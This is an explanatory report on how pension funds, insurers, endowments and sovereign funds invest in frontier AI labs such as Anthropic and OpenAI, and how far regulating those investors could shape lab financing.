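# Pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign funds behind private investment in AI labs, and what regulating them can achieve

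## How does a retirement plan's or insurer's money reach an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general AI models. They have raised much of their money by selling shares privately, to investors they choose, instead of through a stock exchange. Venture capital firms are the most visible buyers, but most of the money they invest belongs to other institutions, called end investors: pension funds, which invest contributions to pay for later retirement benefits; insurers, which invest premiums until claims fall due; university endowments; and sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state. Much of the money held by many of these institutions comes from ordinary households. According to *Private Equity Funds*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a person who belongs to a pension plan or owns an insurance policy may have an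 indirect stake in a private fund.

Governments already regulate some end investors closely, especially insurers, and could in principle use that authority to influence who finances AI. How much influence they could have depends first on how money gets from a retirement plan to a lab and who makes the decisions along the way.

### The fund partnership

A venture capital fund is usually a limited partnership. The general partner is the firm that manages the fund and chooses its investments. The limited partners supply most of the money, risk no more than the sum they have promised, and take no part in management. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Private Funds* (2025), a guide from a law firm that advises both sides, puts the managers' own contribution at between 1% and 5% of most funds. About 70% of the more than 1,670 US funds in the law firm's database are Delaware limited partnerships, so Delaware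 law matters a good deal here.

When a limited partner joins a fund, it signs a commitment to pay in a set sum on request. The general partner issues demands for parts of this sum, known as capital calls, as it finds companies to buy into, often with ten business days' notice. Many funds borrow from a bank against the commitments to buy the shares, and call the money afterwards. A pension plan can therefore have an interest in a company before it has paid anything towards the purchase.

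The fund has a fixed life of about ten years, according to Debevoise & Plimpton, with five or six years of investing followed by four or five of selling. The general partner can usually extend it by two or three years, one year at a time. Limited partners generally cannot withdraw in the meantime. They pay the venture firm an annual fee and a share of the profits, known as carried interest. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, put the fee at 1.5% to 2.5% of the capital under management and the profit share at 20%, sometimes as high as 30%. They cite an estimate by Metrick and Yasuda that more than $23 of every $100 that limited partners invest ends up with the venture firm. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the fee, which the firm collects however the fund performs.

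Investors get money back when the fund sells a holding or when a company it owns goes public. Most prefer cash, but venture funds often give them shares instead after a company lists. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. A pension plan that never decided to buy Anthropic may come to own its listed shares directly in this way, and only then can it decide whether to keep them.

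### Four routes into a lab

The most common arrangement is a commitment to a venture fund, or to a growth fund, which buys minority stakes in somewhat more mature companies. Lawyers call such a fund a blind pool because the limited partner knows the manager's strategy and past record when it signs, but the general partner has yet to pick most of the companies. The general partner chooses the lab, and the limited partner finds out afterwards, most likely from the fund's annual accounts, since the model accounts in KPMG's *Illustrative Financial Statement PE Funds 2025* (2025) include a schedule of investments. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Partners* subchapter, a limited partner may demand information about the partnership's business for a purpose related to its interest, but the general partner may withhold trade secrets and anything else whose disclosure it believes in good faith would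 harm the fund. The public may learn nothing, since private funds have no regular duty of public disclosure. Government pension plans are a partial exception, because freedom-of-information laws may force them to release what they know.

A fund of funds adds a second partnership between the end investor and the lab. The end investor becomes a limited partner in a fund whose manager commits the pooled money to other funds. This suits smaller institutions that cannot meet a leading venture fund's minimum investment. The manager picks the venture firms and the venture firms pick the labs, so the end investor chooses neither. Information about a particular holding passes through two sets of reports before reaching the end investor. Funds of funds also last longer than venture funds, often 12 to 14 years.

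In a co-investment, an end investor buys a stake in one company alongside a fund, often through a vehicle that the general partner sets up for that deal. General partners offer such stakes when a purchase is too large for the fund alone, usually at their own discretion and for little or no fee. The general partner finds the lab and decides whom to invite, but the end investor knows which company it would be investing in and can decline. Some co-investments are instead sold through "overflow" funds, which join a series of deals alongside the main fund. An institution that commits to an overflow fund relies on the manager to choose the companies, as it would in the main fund.

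An end investor with enough staff can also skip the general partner and buy shares directly from the lab in a growth round, a large, late-stage sale of shares by a private company. The investor's own staff choose the lab, and both the lab and the investor know about the holding from the first day. Lerner and Nanda attribute the spread of direct buying to frustration with venture firms' high fees. They cite an estimate by Ewens and Farre-Mensa that non-traditional investors supplied over three-quarters of late-stage venture funding between 2014 and 2016. That figure is old, and it overstates direct buying by pension funds and sovereign funds because it includes mutual funds and hedge funds, which manage other people's money.

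Venture funds worldwide raised $183.1 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, compared with $37.5 billion for co-investment funds and $26.5 billion for funds of funds, according to PitchBook's *Global Private Market Fundraising Report* (Wiek, Mier and colleagues, 2026). These figures cover every industry and exclude direct purchases, because no fund raises that money. They still suggest that blind pools carry far more venture money than the routes on which an end investor approves the company. A few firms also make many of the investment choices. A handful, including Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised roughly a third of the world's venture capital in the first half of 2026, and their largest vehicles were all growth-stage funds. AI companies accounted for 65.5% of the value of US venture deals in 2025, so an institution that commits to a big American venture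 fund will probably own some AI, whatever it thinks of the labs.

### One hundred million dollars, two ways

Suppose a pension plan commits $100 million to a $5 billion fund, giving it a 2% share. The general partner then invests 10% of the fund's money, $500 million, in a single lab. The plan's share of that investment is $10 million. Nobody at the plan approved the investment, and the plan could not have opted out unless it had negotiated special terms in advance.

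Ten per cent is a large position in one company, but within the usual limits. Buyout funds, which take over whole companies, commonly cap a single holding at 20% or 25% of commitments, and venture funds set the cap slightly lower. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026) lists five investment trusts (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange) that held Anthropic stakes in June 2026, ranging from 0.1% to 7.5% of assets. At those percentages, the plan in the example would have between $100,000 and $7.5 million in the lab.

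The plan pays fees of 2% a year on its commitment, or $10 million over five years of investing, which is as much as it has in the lab. If the lab's value then triples, the plan's $10 million becomes $30 million. A general partner entitled to 20% of profits takes $4 million of the $20 million gain, provided the fund as a whole has made money.

Investing through a fund of funds reduces the plan's exposure further. If the plan commits $100 million to a $1 billion fund of funds, and that fund commits $50 million to the same $5 billion venture fund, the fund of funds has $5 million in the lab. The plan's tenth of that is $500,000.

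If the plan instead puts $100 million into a co-investment in the lab, the whole sum, leaving aside expenses, goes into that one company, ten times what the fund commitment delivered. To get the same exposure through the fund, the plan would have had to commit $1 billion, a fifth of the total. The more important difference for regulation is that a co-investment requires the plan to make a decision about the lab. Its staff have to look at the company, and somebody has to sign, before the money moves. An authority with power over the plan could ask about that decision or forbid it. With the fund commitment, the plan decided only to trust a manager, possibly several years before the manager bought the shares.

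### Why limited partners stay passive

The textbook explanation for why limited partners stay out of management is that, under partnership law, those who take part in control of the business risk losing their limited liability. Delaware's statute has a mild version of this rule. A limited partner who takes part in control is liable only to people who dealt with the partnership and reasonably believed, based on the limited partner's conduct, that that partner was a general partner.

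The statute then gives a long list of safe harbours, which are activities that do not count as taking part in control. Under the Delaware Code, a limited partner may advise the general partner on any matter, sit on a committee, vote on removing the general partner, and act on the making of particular investments without risking its limited liability. Some states have gone further. Minnesota has abolished the control rule, according to Aaron Hall's *Limited Partnerships*, a guide to the state's law, so a limited partner there keeps its protection even if it helps run the business.

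So, at least in Delaware, fear of liability explains less of limited partners' passivity than the textbook account suggests, and their contracts explain more. The safe harbours protect a limited partner that exercises power, but the statute expressly provides that they do not grant any. Limited partners may vote only on matters that the statute or an agreement reserves for them, or that the general partner chooses to put to them, and the partnership agreement may deny them any vote at all. Delaware's liability rules would therefore do little to stop a government from giving pension funds a say over a fund's AI holdings. The obstacle would be the signed partnership agreement, which in most cases leaves investment decisions to the general partner for ten years.

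Limited partners also have a commercial reason, the fear of losing access to the best funds. In the mid-1990s the California Public Employees' Retirement System, one of the largest American pension funds, led a group that pushed to overhaul how private equity managers were paid. Lerner and Nanda report that both venture and buyout funds shunned the group, and consider the fear of a repeat reasonable.

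### The influence that remains

Most funds have an advisory committee of limited partners' representatives. The general partner chooses which limited partners are represented, usually those with large commitments or a long relationship with the firm. The committee approves transactions in which the general partner has a conflict of interest, and it can waive some of the fund's investment limits. It does not pick companies, but a general partner might need its consent to exceed the cap on a single company, and that is about all the say it has over an AI holding.

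Side letters are more flexible. *Side Letter Governance* (Nili and De Fontenay, 2023) defines them as confidential agreements that give individual investors special rights beyond those of the fund's other investors. Its evidence comes from buyout funds, but Cooley's *Primer Side Letters in Private Equity and Venture Capital Funds* describes the same device in venture capital. An investor can use a side letter to obtain extra information or to stay out of investments that its policies or the law forbid, commonly tobacco, alcohol or firearms. A side letter could include a similar clause about AI labs, but it would bind the fund only in its dealings with that investor. The fund could still invest in the lab with other investors' money.

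Limited partners can't easily force a fund to stop. They can end the investment period or the fund without proving misconduct if the agreement allows it, but this typically requires votes from investors holding 75% to 90% of the commitments. The plan with 2% would need the support of other investors holding at least 73%.

The remaining way for limited partners to influence a venture firm is to decline to invest in its next fund, since the firm must keep raising new funds to stay in business. This is probably the strongest influence an ordinary limited partner has, but it works slowly and doesn't affect existing holdings. It is weakest against firms with more willing investors than they need. Sovereign funds do better than most limited partners because their large commitments let them bargain for lower fees, regular meetings with the investment team and priority on co-investments.

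### Which end investors have a supervisor

All this matters for regulation only where the end investor is a supervised institution, meaning one that a public authority can examine and order to change its investments or hold more capital. US insurers are a clear example. *Raising Private Capital from U.S. Insurance Companies* (Young 2026) describes how state laws limit the assets insurers may hold and require them to report each year whether their capital is sufficient for the risks they run. If an insurer's capital falls too far below the requirement, its state regulator can order it to stop writing new business and, in an extreme case, place it in receivership. Insurers must also list their interests in private funds on Schedule BA of the annual statement, so the regulator at least knows the stake exists.

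Many other end investors, including most US public pension plans (which cover state and local government employees) and most university endowments, have no financial supervisor of this kind. The main federal pension statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, governs private employers' plans and does not directly apply to public ones, although Debevoise & Plimpton note that a number of states have similar rules. A public plan's trustees have legal duties and answer to a legislature or to the plan's members. But no outside authority routinely examines the plan's portfolio with the power to make it sell a holding or set aside capital against a stake in a venture fund. The SEC's oversight of fund managers does not extend to the pension plans that invest in their funds.

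## Which institutions have put money into frontier labs?

Anthropic's investors are unusually easy to identify because the company named its main backers as it raised money privately, then filed a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It named a few pension and sovereign funds without disclosing how much they paid. For most other institutions, the evidence is indirect, such as a journalist's report of a stake or a pension plan's published commitment to a venture fund that might own part of a lab.

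### The funds named in Anthropic's private rounds

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic raised $108 billion in three growth rounds, Series F, G and H. It listed its significant investors for Series F (Anthropic, 2025) and Series H (Anthropic, 2026). GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, led Series G with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026).

| Round | Announced | Money raised | Value of Anthropic after the round | Pension funds named | Sovereign funds named |
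|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority |
| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | None | GIC |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | None | GIC, MGX, Temasek |

A fund missing from a row may still have invested, because Anthropic named only the investors it considered significant and GIC named only itself and Coatue. Of the $65 billion in Series H, $15 billion was money that large cloud companies had already promised.

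One of the five funds is Canadian, two belong to Singapore, one to Qatar and one to Abu Dhabi, so a US rule for pension plans or insurers would bind none of them. Most of the other names on the two Anthropic lists are firms that manage other people's money, such as Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and Lightspeed. Pension and sovereign funds make up only three of the 22 investors named for Series F. For Series H, they make up three of 28, excluding the cloud and chip companies. Any American pension money in these rounds probably came through the managers, and the lists don't show how much there was.

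Ontario Teachers', which pays the pensions of teachers in the Canadian province, is the only pension fund on either list. Anthropic named the plan itself rather than a fund manager, which suggests that the plan bought its shares directly. A supervisor with the right powers could have questioned or blocked such a purchase. The plan's absence from the Series H list doesn't show whether it kept its shares, sold them or bought a smaller amount.

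Of the sovereign funds, GIC has the longest documented record of investing in frontier labs. It described its investment in Anthropic's Series F as significant, then led Series G and co-led Series H. GIC did not publish how much it invested, but the amount was probably large because a lead investor usually takes one of the larger stakes. It also planned to stay invested after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

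Temasek, a state-owned investment company, was another Singaporean investor in Series H. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that focuses on AI, has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least one state has money in two competing labs.

Early buyers had made large gains on paper before Anthropic listed. Subtracting the new money from each round's valuation gives the implied value of the existing shares, which was $350 billion in Series G and $900 billion in Series H. On that basis, $100 million invested in Series F would have been worth about $190 million in February 2026 and $450 million in May, assuming Anthropic issued few other shares in between. An institution's exposure to a lab can grow more than fourfold in nine months without it buying more shares, so a regulator that looked only at new purchases would miss most of the increase.

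### North Carolina

Among American public pension plans, North Carolina's comes closest to having a documented stake in a lab, although the state's published lists of commitments do not name Anthropic. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026), a local television report from four days after the listing, describes the offering as major money for the state. The investor is the North Carolina Investment Authority, which the state legislature created in 2025 to manage public money, including state employees' pensions.

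The most likely match in the North Carolina Investment Authority's own records is a $200 million commitment through Baillie Gifford, a Scottish investment manager. *Select Investment Commitments Since November 19, 2025 NCIA Meeting* (2026), which the agency gave to its board on 25 February 2026, lists it as a "co-investment in late stage technology company".

The dates are consistent with an investment in Anthropic. The state made the commitment between the two board meetings, and GIC announced Series G on 12 February. Baillie Gifford is listed among Anthropic's significant investors in both Series F and Series H. But Baillie Gifford buys into many late-stage technology companies, and the list covers only selected commitments, so the state's reported Anthropic stake could come from a different deal, and its route and amount are inferences.

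If the inference is right, somebody at the agency, or on its board, had the chance to refuse Anthropic in particular.

The state pension plan held $141.5 billion at the end of 2025 (North Carolina Investment Authority, *N.C. Investment Authority Votes to Approve Strategic Asset Allocation, Staff Compensation Plan*, 2026), so the $200 million is only about 0.14% of its assets. If the state did buy Anthropic at the Series G price, the stake would have been worth around $470 million at the Series H price in May, by the same arithmetic as before. The state's retirement systems passed $150 billion in August (North Carolina Investment Authority, 2026), so the holding would still have been only about 0.3% of the total.

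Brad Briner, the state treasurer and chair of the agency's board, said at its February meeting that an extra percentage point of return each year would soon let the state raise payments to retirees and reduce what it pays into the plan. A $200 million stake would have to grow roughly eightfold within a year to add even one percentage point to that year's return. At the same meeting, the board approved bonuses for investment staff who beat the plan's assumed return of 6.5% by a significant margin. That gives the staff a reason to look for fast-growing companies, whether or not any one company changes the plan's finances.

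The agency filed the Baillie Gifford commitment under public equity, the heading for shares that trade on an exchange, even though co-investments of this kind are normally in private companies. A researcher adding up pension money in AI labs would have missed it by counting only the plan's private equity and venture holdings.

The same list shows that North Carolina promised $1 billion to blind pools, in this case several growth and venture funds run by Andreessen Horowitz. That is five times what it put into the Baillie Gifford deal. If those funds invested a tenth of their money in one lab, the state would have $100 million in that lab without having approved the investment. A state official who wanted to limit the plan's exposure to AI would need to look at the fund commitments as closely as at the named deal.

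The state nevertheless co-invests regularly. In February the agency also had a $100 million account with Hg, a private equity firm, for technology co-investments, and was negotiating more large private equity deals like it. The North Carolina Investment Authority's *Select Investment Commitments Since Feb. 25, 2026 NCIA Meeting* lists a $300 million co-investment in retail technology with Providence, another private equity firm, and $370 million for an early-stage venture fund run by Y Combinator.

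### Pension plans behind venture funds

Other public plans have stakes in Anthropic that they did not choose individually. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, an article for the technology news site The Information, that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from the lab's listing. Some plans hold their stakes through Spark Capital, a venture firm that invested in Anthropic early.

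TCDRS, a Texas pension plan for county and district employees, recorded commitments of $30 million to Spark Capital VIII and $60 million to Spark Capital Growth Fund V on 22 December 2023. These public records are good evidence that the plan has money with an Anthropic investor, but weaker evidence that it owns any of Anthropic. Spark had led a funding round for the lab seven months earlier, so Spark's first Anthropic shares probably belong to older funds, though the newer funds may have bought in later.

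Even if each of the two funds put a tenth of its money into Anthropic, the Texas plan would have paid $9 million for its share of the lab, before fees. That is less than a twentieth of the North Carolina co-investment. An outsider would need the funds' schedules of investments to find the real figure.

The plans' venture portfolios give a rough upper limit on stakes like these. The California Public Employees' Retirement System had the largest among US pension funds in January 2026, worth $8.73 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Kaiser Permanente's pension plan came second with $4.78 billion. The ten largest portfolios totaled $30.37 billion across all companies and industries, less than half of what Anthropic raised in Series H alone. The limit is rough because it leaves out private stakes that a plan files under another heading, as North Carolina did, and because it predates the jump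 in Anthropic's valuation between February and May.

### Endowments and insurers

Anthropic named no university endowment or insurer among the significant investors in its Series F or Series H. This is only weak evidence that they didn't invest, because endowments have backed venture funds for decades, and when a venture fund buys into a lab, the lab lists the venture firm rather than the fund's investors. Freedom-of-information law may require a public university, like a public pension plan, to release its list of funds, but private universities generally have no such duty.

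Insurers' investments are easier to start tracing because their Schedule BA filings name the funds they hold, but a regulator still has to find out what each fund owns. Insurers' money could also have reached Anthropic through the large managers on its investor lists. Blackstone and Brookfield, for example, manage assets for both insurers and pension plans. Outsiders can't tell whether an insurer's money was involved without the accounts of the particular fund that bought the shares.

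### Anthropic's largest shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus gives firmer figures, but mainly for shareholders other than pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign funds. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the lab and Google 13.4% after the public offering and an accompanying private sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the two stakes at over $300 billion at the offer price.

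Amazon could own considerably more. In 2023 and 2024 it invested partly through notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. It has exchanged only some of them. Exchanging the rest would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which used the slightly different percentages in the preliminary prospectus.

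Amazon and Google have business reasons to own part of Anthropic that a pension plan lacks, because they supply it with computing power and sell its models to their own customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic described them and Microsoft as at once investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Pension and insurance rules do not govern what Amazon and Google buy, so those rules do not cover at least 28% of Anthropic. Pension funds own shares in both companies, and through them a little of Anthropic, but selling Amazon shares to another investor would take no money away from the lab.

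The prospectus is much less useful for finding pension plans. US rules require a company to identify its directors, its top executives and holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. At a company worth over $1 trillion, a 5% stake costs more than $50 billion, more than the combined venture portfolios of the ten largest US pension investors. If a venture firm were big enough to cross the threshold, the prospectus would list the firm but not its limited partners.

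The November listing raised more than the three private rounds put together. The public offering brought in about $81 billion. At the same time, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. The total came to nearly $120 billion with the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, including about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders who sold. Zinner points out that $12.5 billion of the private sale replaced financing that Google and AMD had already agreed to provide, so it gave Anthropic the cash sooner without adding to the amount available.

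Institutions that bought shares in the private rounds can eventually sell them on an exchange, but they have little say over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two main classes of stock with equal rights to profits. Class N, which has almost no votes, belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Financial investors, including pension and sovereign funds, therefore probably hold Class A, which carries one vote per share.

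Those votes are too few to overrule the founders. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and all the Class A holders divide the rest. The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the lab, elects the other four directors. Even if a government ordered every pension plan to vote its Anthropic shares a particular way, the plans would lose any general vote on which the founders disagreed.

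### Which labs remain private

Two of the three best-known American labs now have shares that anyone can buy. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, which went public in June 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion counting the underwriters' option, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An institution that wants a stake in xAI also has to invest in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) already treated SpaceX as Anthropic's competitor in AI.

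By then, OpenAI had only submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company needs to file with the SEC before it can sell shares to the public. It announced the submission on 8 June, but had not settled on a date for the sale and warned that "it may be a while". Smaller labs, such as Mistral in France and Safe Superintelligence in the United States, have also raised their money privately.

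While OpenAI stays private, a pension plan can buy its shares only through a fund, a co-investment or a direct purchase, and rules on end investors could still affect whether the plan buys. A plan can buy Anthropic or SpaceX shares from any willing seller on the exchange, and the labs receive nothing from the trade.

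## How much of the money comes from supervised institutions, and who can measure it?

A rule on pension funds or insurers can affect a private lab only to the extent that the lab depends on their money. Three technology companies promised 90% of the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced on 31 March 2026. Large cloud companies supplied 23% of Anthropic's $65 billion Series H, announced eight weeks later, so a much larger share could have come from pension funds and insurers. Neither lab published what each financial investor paid, so outsiders have to estimate the share from supervised institutions. For Series H, it was probably between 3% and 29%, and much of that range depends on whether pension funds count as supervised.

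### Who paid for the two rounds

Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's $122 billion round, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, put in $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported that OpenAI also sold about $3 billion of shares to individual clients of three large banks. That leaves about $9 billion, or 7% of the round, for everyone else. OpenAI (2026) named Microsoft and 24 financial investors who shared that remainder, an average of no more than $360 million each.

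OpenAI may never receive $35 billion of the $122 billion, because Amazon owes that part of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Without it, the round totals $87 billion, and the $9 billion is about 10% of that.

In Anthropic's round, by contrast, cloud companies supplied $15 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, and other investors supplied the remaining $50 billion. That $50 billion includes money from three memory-chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, but Anthropic did not disclose how much each contributed.

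| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic Series H, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | | |
| Technology companies, where the amount is known | $110 billion | $15 billion |
| Individuals, through banks | About $3 billion | None disclosed |
| Everyone else | About $9 billion | $50 billion |
| **Number of investors named under "everyone else"** | | |
| Technology companies, amount unknown | 1 | 3 |
| Sovereign funds | 2 | 3 |
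| Managers of pension and endowment money | 1 | 0 |
| Managers of mutual funds and other share portfolios | 6 | 5 |
| Venture, growth, hedge and other private investment firms | 15 | 20 |

The lower half of the table counts named investors, which gives little indication of how much money each one put in. A sovereign fund that co-led a round, as GIC did in Series H, may have paid more than several venture firms together. Some of the classifications are also judgement calls. BlackRock, for instance, runs both share portfolios and private funds, and Jane Street is a trading firm that invests its own money.

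The only pension and endowment manager is UC Investments, which invests for the University of California's retirement plan and endowment. OpenAI named it as a significant participant, so its stake is better documented than North Carolina's probable stake in Anthropic. OpenAI did not disclose how much UC Investments paid or whether the money belonged to pensioners or to the university.

Part of Anthropic's $65 billion may be money it received in earlier years. *Anthropic stock*, a page by Forge, a broker of private companies' shares, lists four classes of Series H shares that add up to the full amount. Most of the money bought shares at $589.01 each, but two classes, worth $5.5 billion together, cost only $20.93 and $50.48 a share. Those prices are ten times the $2.09 and $5.05 at which Amazon can exchange its notes for shares, which a later ten-for-one share split would explain. The $5.5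 billion is therefore probably earlier loans that converted into shares. If Anthropic counted it separately from the cloud companies' $15 billion, other investors supplied $44.5 billion of new money.

The same figures show how much a share of the money can differ from a share of the company. At $589.01 each, the cheap shares were worth about $96 billion, well above the $59.5 billion that investors paid for all the full-price shares.

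### A range for the supervised share

Supervised institutions could have provided none of the money in either round. Neither lab named an insurer or a pension fund with a financial supervisor, and the venture firms they listed could in principle have raised all their money from wealthy families and universities. Supervised institutions could have provided at most 7% of OpenAI's round and 77% of Anthropic's, which is what remains after subtracting the known amounts from individuals and technology companies. The actual shares must be lower, because sovereign funds also invested in both rounds.

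Narrowing this range requires some knowledge of who owns the funds that bought the shares. The SEC collects that information from fund managers on the confidential Form PF and publishes the totals. The figures below, for the second quarter of 2025, come from the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026).

| Owner | All private funds | Large private equity funds | Large hedge funds |
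|---|---|---|---|
| State and local government pension plans | 12.6% | 16.4% | 11.4% |
| Other pension plans | 8.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Insurers | 5.3% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Sovereign funds and foreign official institutions | 7.7% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Non-profits, including many endowments | 8.6% | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Individuals | 11.9% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Banks | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Other private funds | 20.1% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
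| Everyone else, including unknown owners | 24.3% | 24.1% | 18.9% |

Pension plans and insurers together own 25.9% of all these funds, 28.6% of the large private equity funds and 24.4% of the large hedge funds. The SEC publishes no such breakdown for venture funds, so any estimate for them has to rely on figures for the other fund types.

A low estimate counts only insurers, the clearest case of a supervised institution in the United States, and uses their smallest share in the table, 3.8%. Applying that share to the money from everyone else gives $340 million for OpenAI and $1.9 billion for Anthropic.

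A high estimate also counts every pension plan and uses the private equity column, which gives a share of 28.6%. Another 23.4% belongs to other private funds, and pension plans and insurers invest in those too. If the owners of those funds resemble the other owners in the column, the share rises to 28.6 ÷ 76.6, or 37.3%. That comes to $3.4 billion for OpenAI and $18.7 billion for Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic Series H |
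|---|---|---|
| Certain minimum | 0% | 0% |
| Low estimate | 0.3% | 3% |
| High estimate | 3% | 29% |
| Certain maximum | 7% | 77% |

Both estimates treat all the money from everyone else as if it came through private funds. That probably makes them too high, because sovereign funds and chip makers invested for themselves, and mutual funds invested for their own shareholders, many of them households. Both also assume that the funds behind the labs have typical owners, which may be wrong. On average, weighted by fund size, the five largest investors in a venture fund own 46.6% of it, so one insurer or pension plan can greatly change a fund's mix of owners. The estimates also count none of the unknown owners as pension plans or insurers, which tends to make them too low.

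The estimates depend more on the definition of "supervised" than on any of this. State and local plans, most of which have no financial supervisor, supply more than half of the 28.6%. Leaving them out cuts the high estimate for Series H from 29% to 12%. Supervised institutions in this strict sense probably provided between 3% and 12% of Anthropic's round and about 1% or less of OpenAI's.

### Pension funds' venture commitments for a whole year

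US pension funds awarded $9.25 billion of venture capital mandates in 2025, according to S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026). That was 39% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2022, but only about a seventh of the amount raised in Series H. European pension funds awarded $485 million, less than 1% of the round.

Only a small part of that money could have gone to any one lab, because the mandates cover every industry and managers draw the money down over several years. If every manager had put a tenth of its 2025 mandates into Anthropic, US pension funds would have supplied $925 million, or 1.4% of Series H.

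The high estimate of $18.7 billion looks doubtful because it is twice what US pension funds promised to all venture managers in a year. It is still possible, since part of the money could have come from insurers and foreign plans, from commitments that plans made in earlier years, or from holdings that plans file under other headings, as North Carolina did. Luke Riela of Meketa, a consulting firm for institutional investors, told S&P Global that the growing supply of co-investments could also be drawing pension funds to venture capital.

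### What regulators learn from fund managers

A US regulator seeking a better number would start with the firms that manage the funds, but many venture firms report very little. Investment advisers above a certain size normally have to register with the SEC, but Congress exempted those that advise only venture capital funds. Under the SEC's definition, a venture fund can put no more than 20% of its capital into anything other than shares it buys directly from private companies, not counting cash and similar short-term holdings. It must also borrow little and not let investors withdraw on demand.

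AI lab shares that a fund buys from employees or earlier investors count against the 20% limit. A firm that wants to buy many shares this way has to register, as Andreessen Horowitz did in 2019. Hedge fund and private equity firms cannot use the venture exemption. The firms that make the largest investments in labs are therefore more likely to be registered than a typical venture firm.

Three forms supply most of what the SEC knows:

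- **Form D** is a short public notice that a fund files when it raises money without a public offering. It gives the fund's name, its managers, the amount sold and the number of investors, but names neither the investors nor the companies the fund will buy.
- **Form ADV** is the public form that advisers use to describe their business. Exempt venture advisers fill in parts of it. For each fund they give its size, the number of owners and the percentages that belong to foreigners and to funds of funds. They do not say how much belongs to pension plans or insurers.
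- **Form PF** is the confidential form behind the ownership table. Only registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds file it, according to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*.

The ownership table therefore misses every fund whose manager uses the venture exemption, however large the fund. Managers reported 3,611 venture funds on Form PF in the second quarter of 2025, with net assets of $435 billion. That is under 3% of the $16.7 trillion in all the funds the SEC covered. The missing funds could have quite different owners from those in the table.

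Form D has no such exemption for venture firms, but it is a poor guide to the amounts raised. Altss' *Private Fund Formation in Q1 2026*, from a company that sells data on investors, counted 5,765 filings by private funds in the first three months of the year, but only $6.3 billion across 165 reported venture raises. PitchBook's worldwide total was $183.1 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. The two figures cover different places and periods, but the gap suggests that the filings leave out much of the money.

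Even Form PF would not show how much pension money is in OpenAI. Fund managers report what types of investor own each fund, but they do not have to list the fund's minority stakes company by company. The SEC can see that insurers own 6% of a fund, but not whether the fund owns part of a lab. It shares the data with other federal financial regulators and publishes only totals, usually at least six months old.

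The SEC tried to go further in 2023 with rules that would have required registered private-fund advisers to send their investors quarterly statements of fees and performance, and would have restricted the special terms that any adviser, exempt or not, could give to favoured investors. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck the rules down in June 2024, holding that Congress had not given the SEC the power to make them. The rules would have helped limited partners compare costs but would not have required a public list of what each fund owned, so their defeat matters more as a sign of how little the SEC can demand of fund managers without a new law.

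The European Union requires somewhat more reporting. Under its Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive, managers report each fund's main holdings and the types of investor behind it to a national regulator. An American firm that markets a fund to European investors has to file similar reports on that fund. Smaller managers need only register, and they report less. A manager whose funds do not borrow counts as smaller if they lock investors in for at least five years and hold up to €500 million in total. Many European venture firms are under that limit.

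The directive also requires fully authorised managers to notify their regulator when a fund's voting rights in an unlisted company reach 10%, and again at higher levels. But the rule applies only to companies based in the EU, so it covers stakes in Mistral but not in OpenAI.

### What the investors report

Regulators can also start from what pension plans and insurers report about themselves. In their public annual statements, American insurers list each fund interest on Schedule BA, with its cost, its value and the amount they still owe on the commitment. If an insurer buys a lab's shares directly, it lists them by company name on Schedule D.

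European insurers have to go further and look through a fund to what it owns, but their look-through template groups the fund's holdings by type of asset, country and currency instead of naming them. A stake in OpenAI is included in the total for unlisted American shares in dollars. The supervisor can see roughly how much venture risk the insurer carries, but not which companies it comes from.

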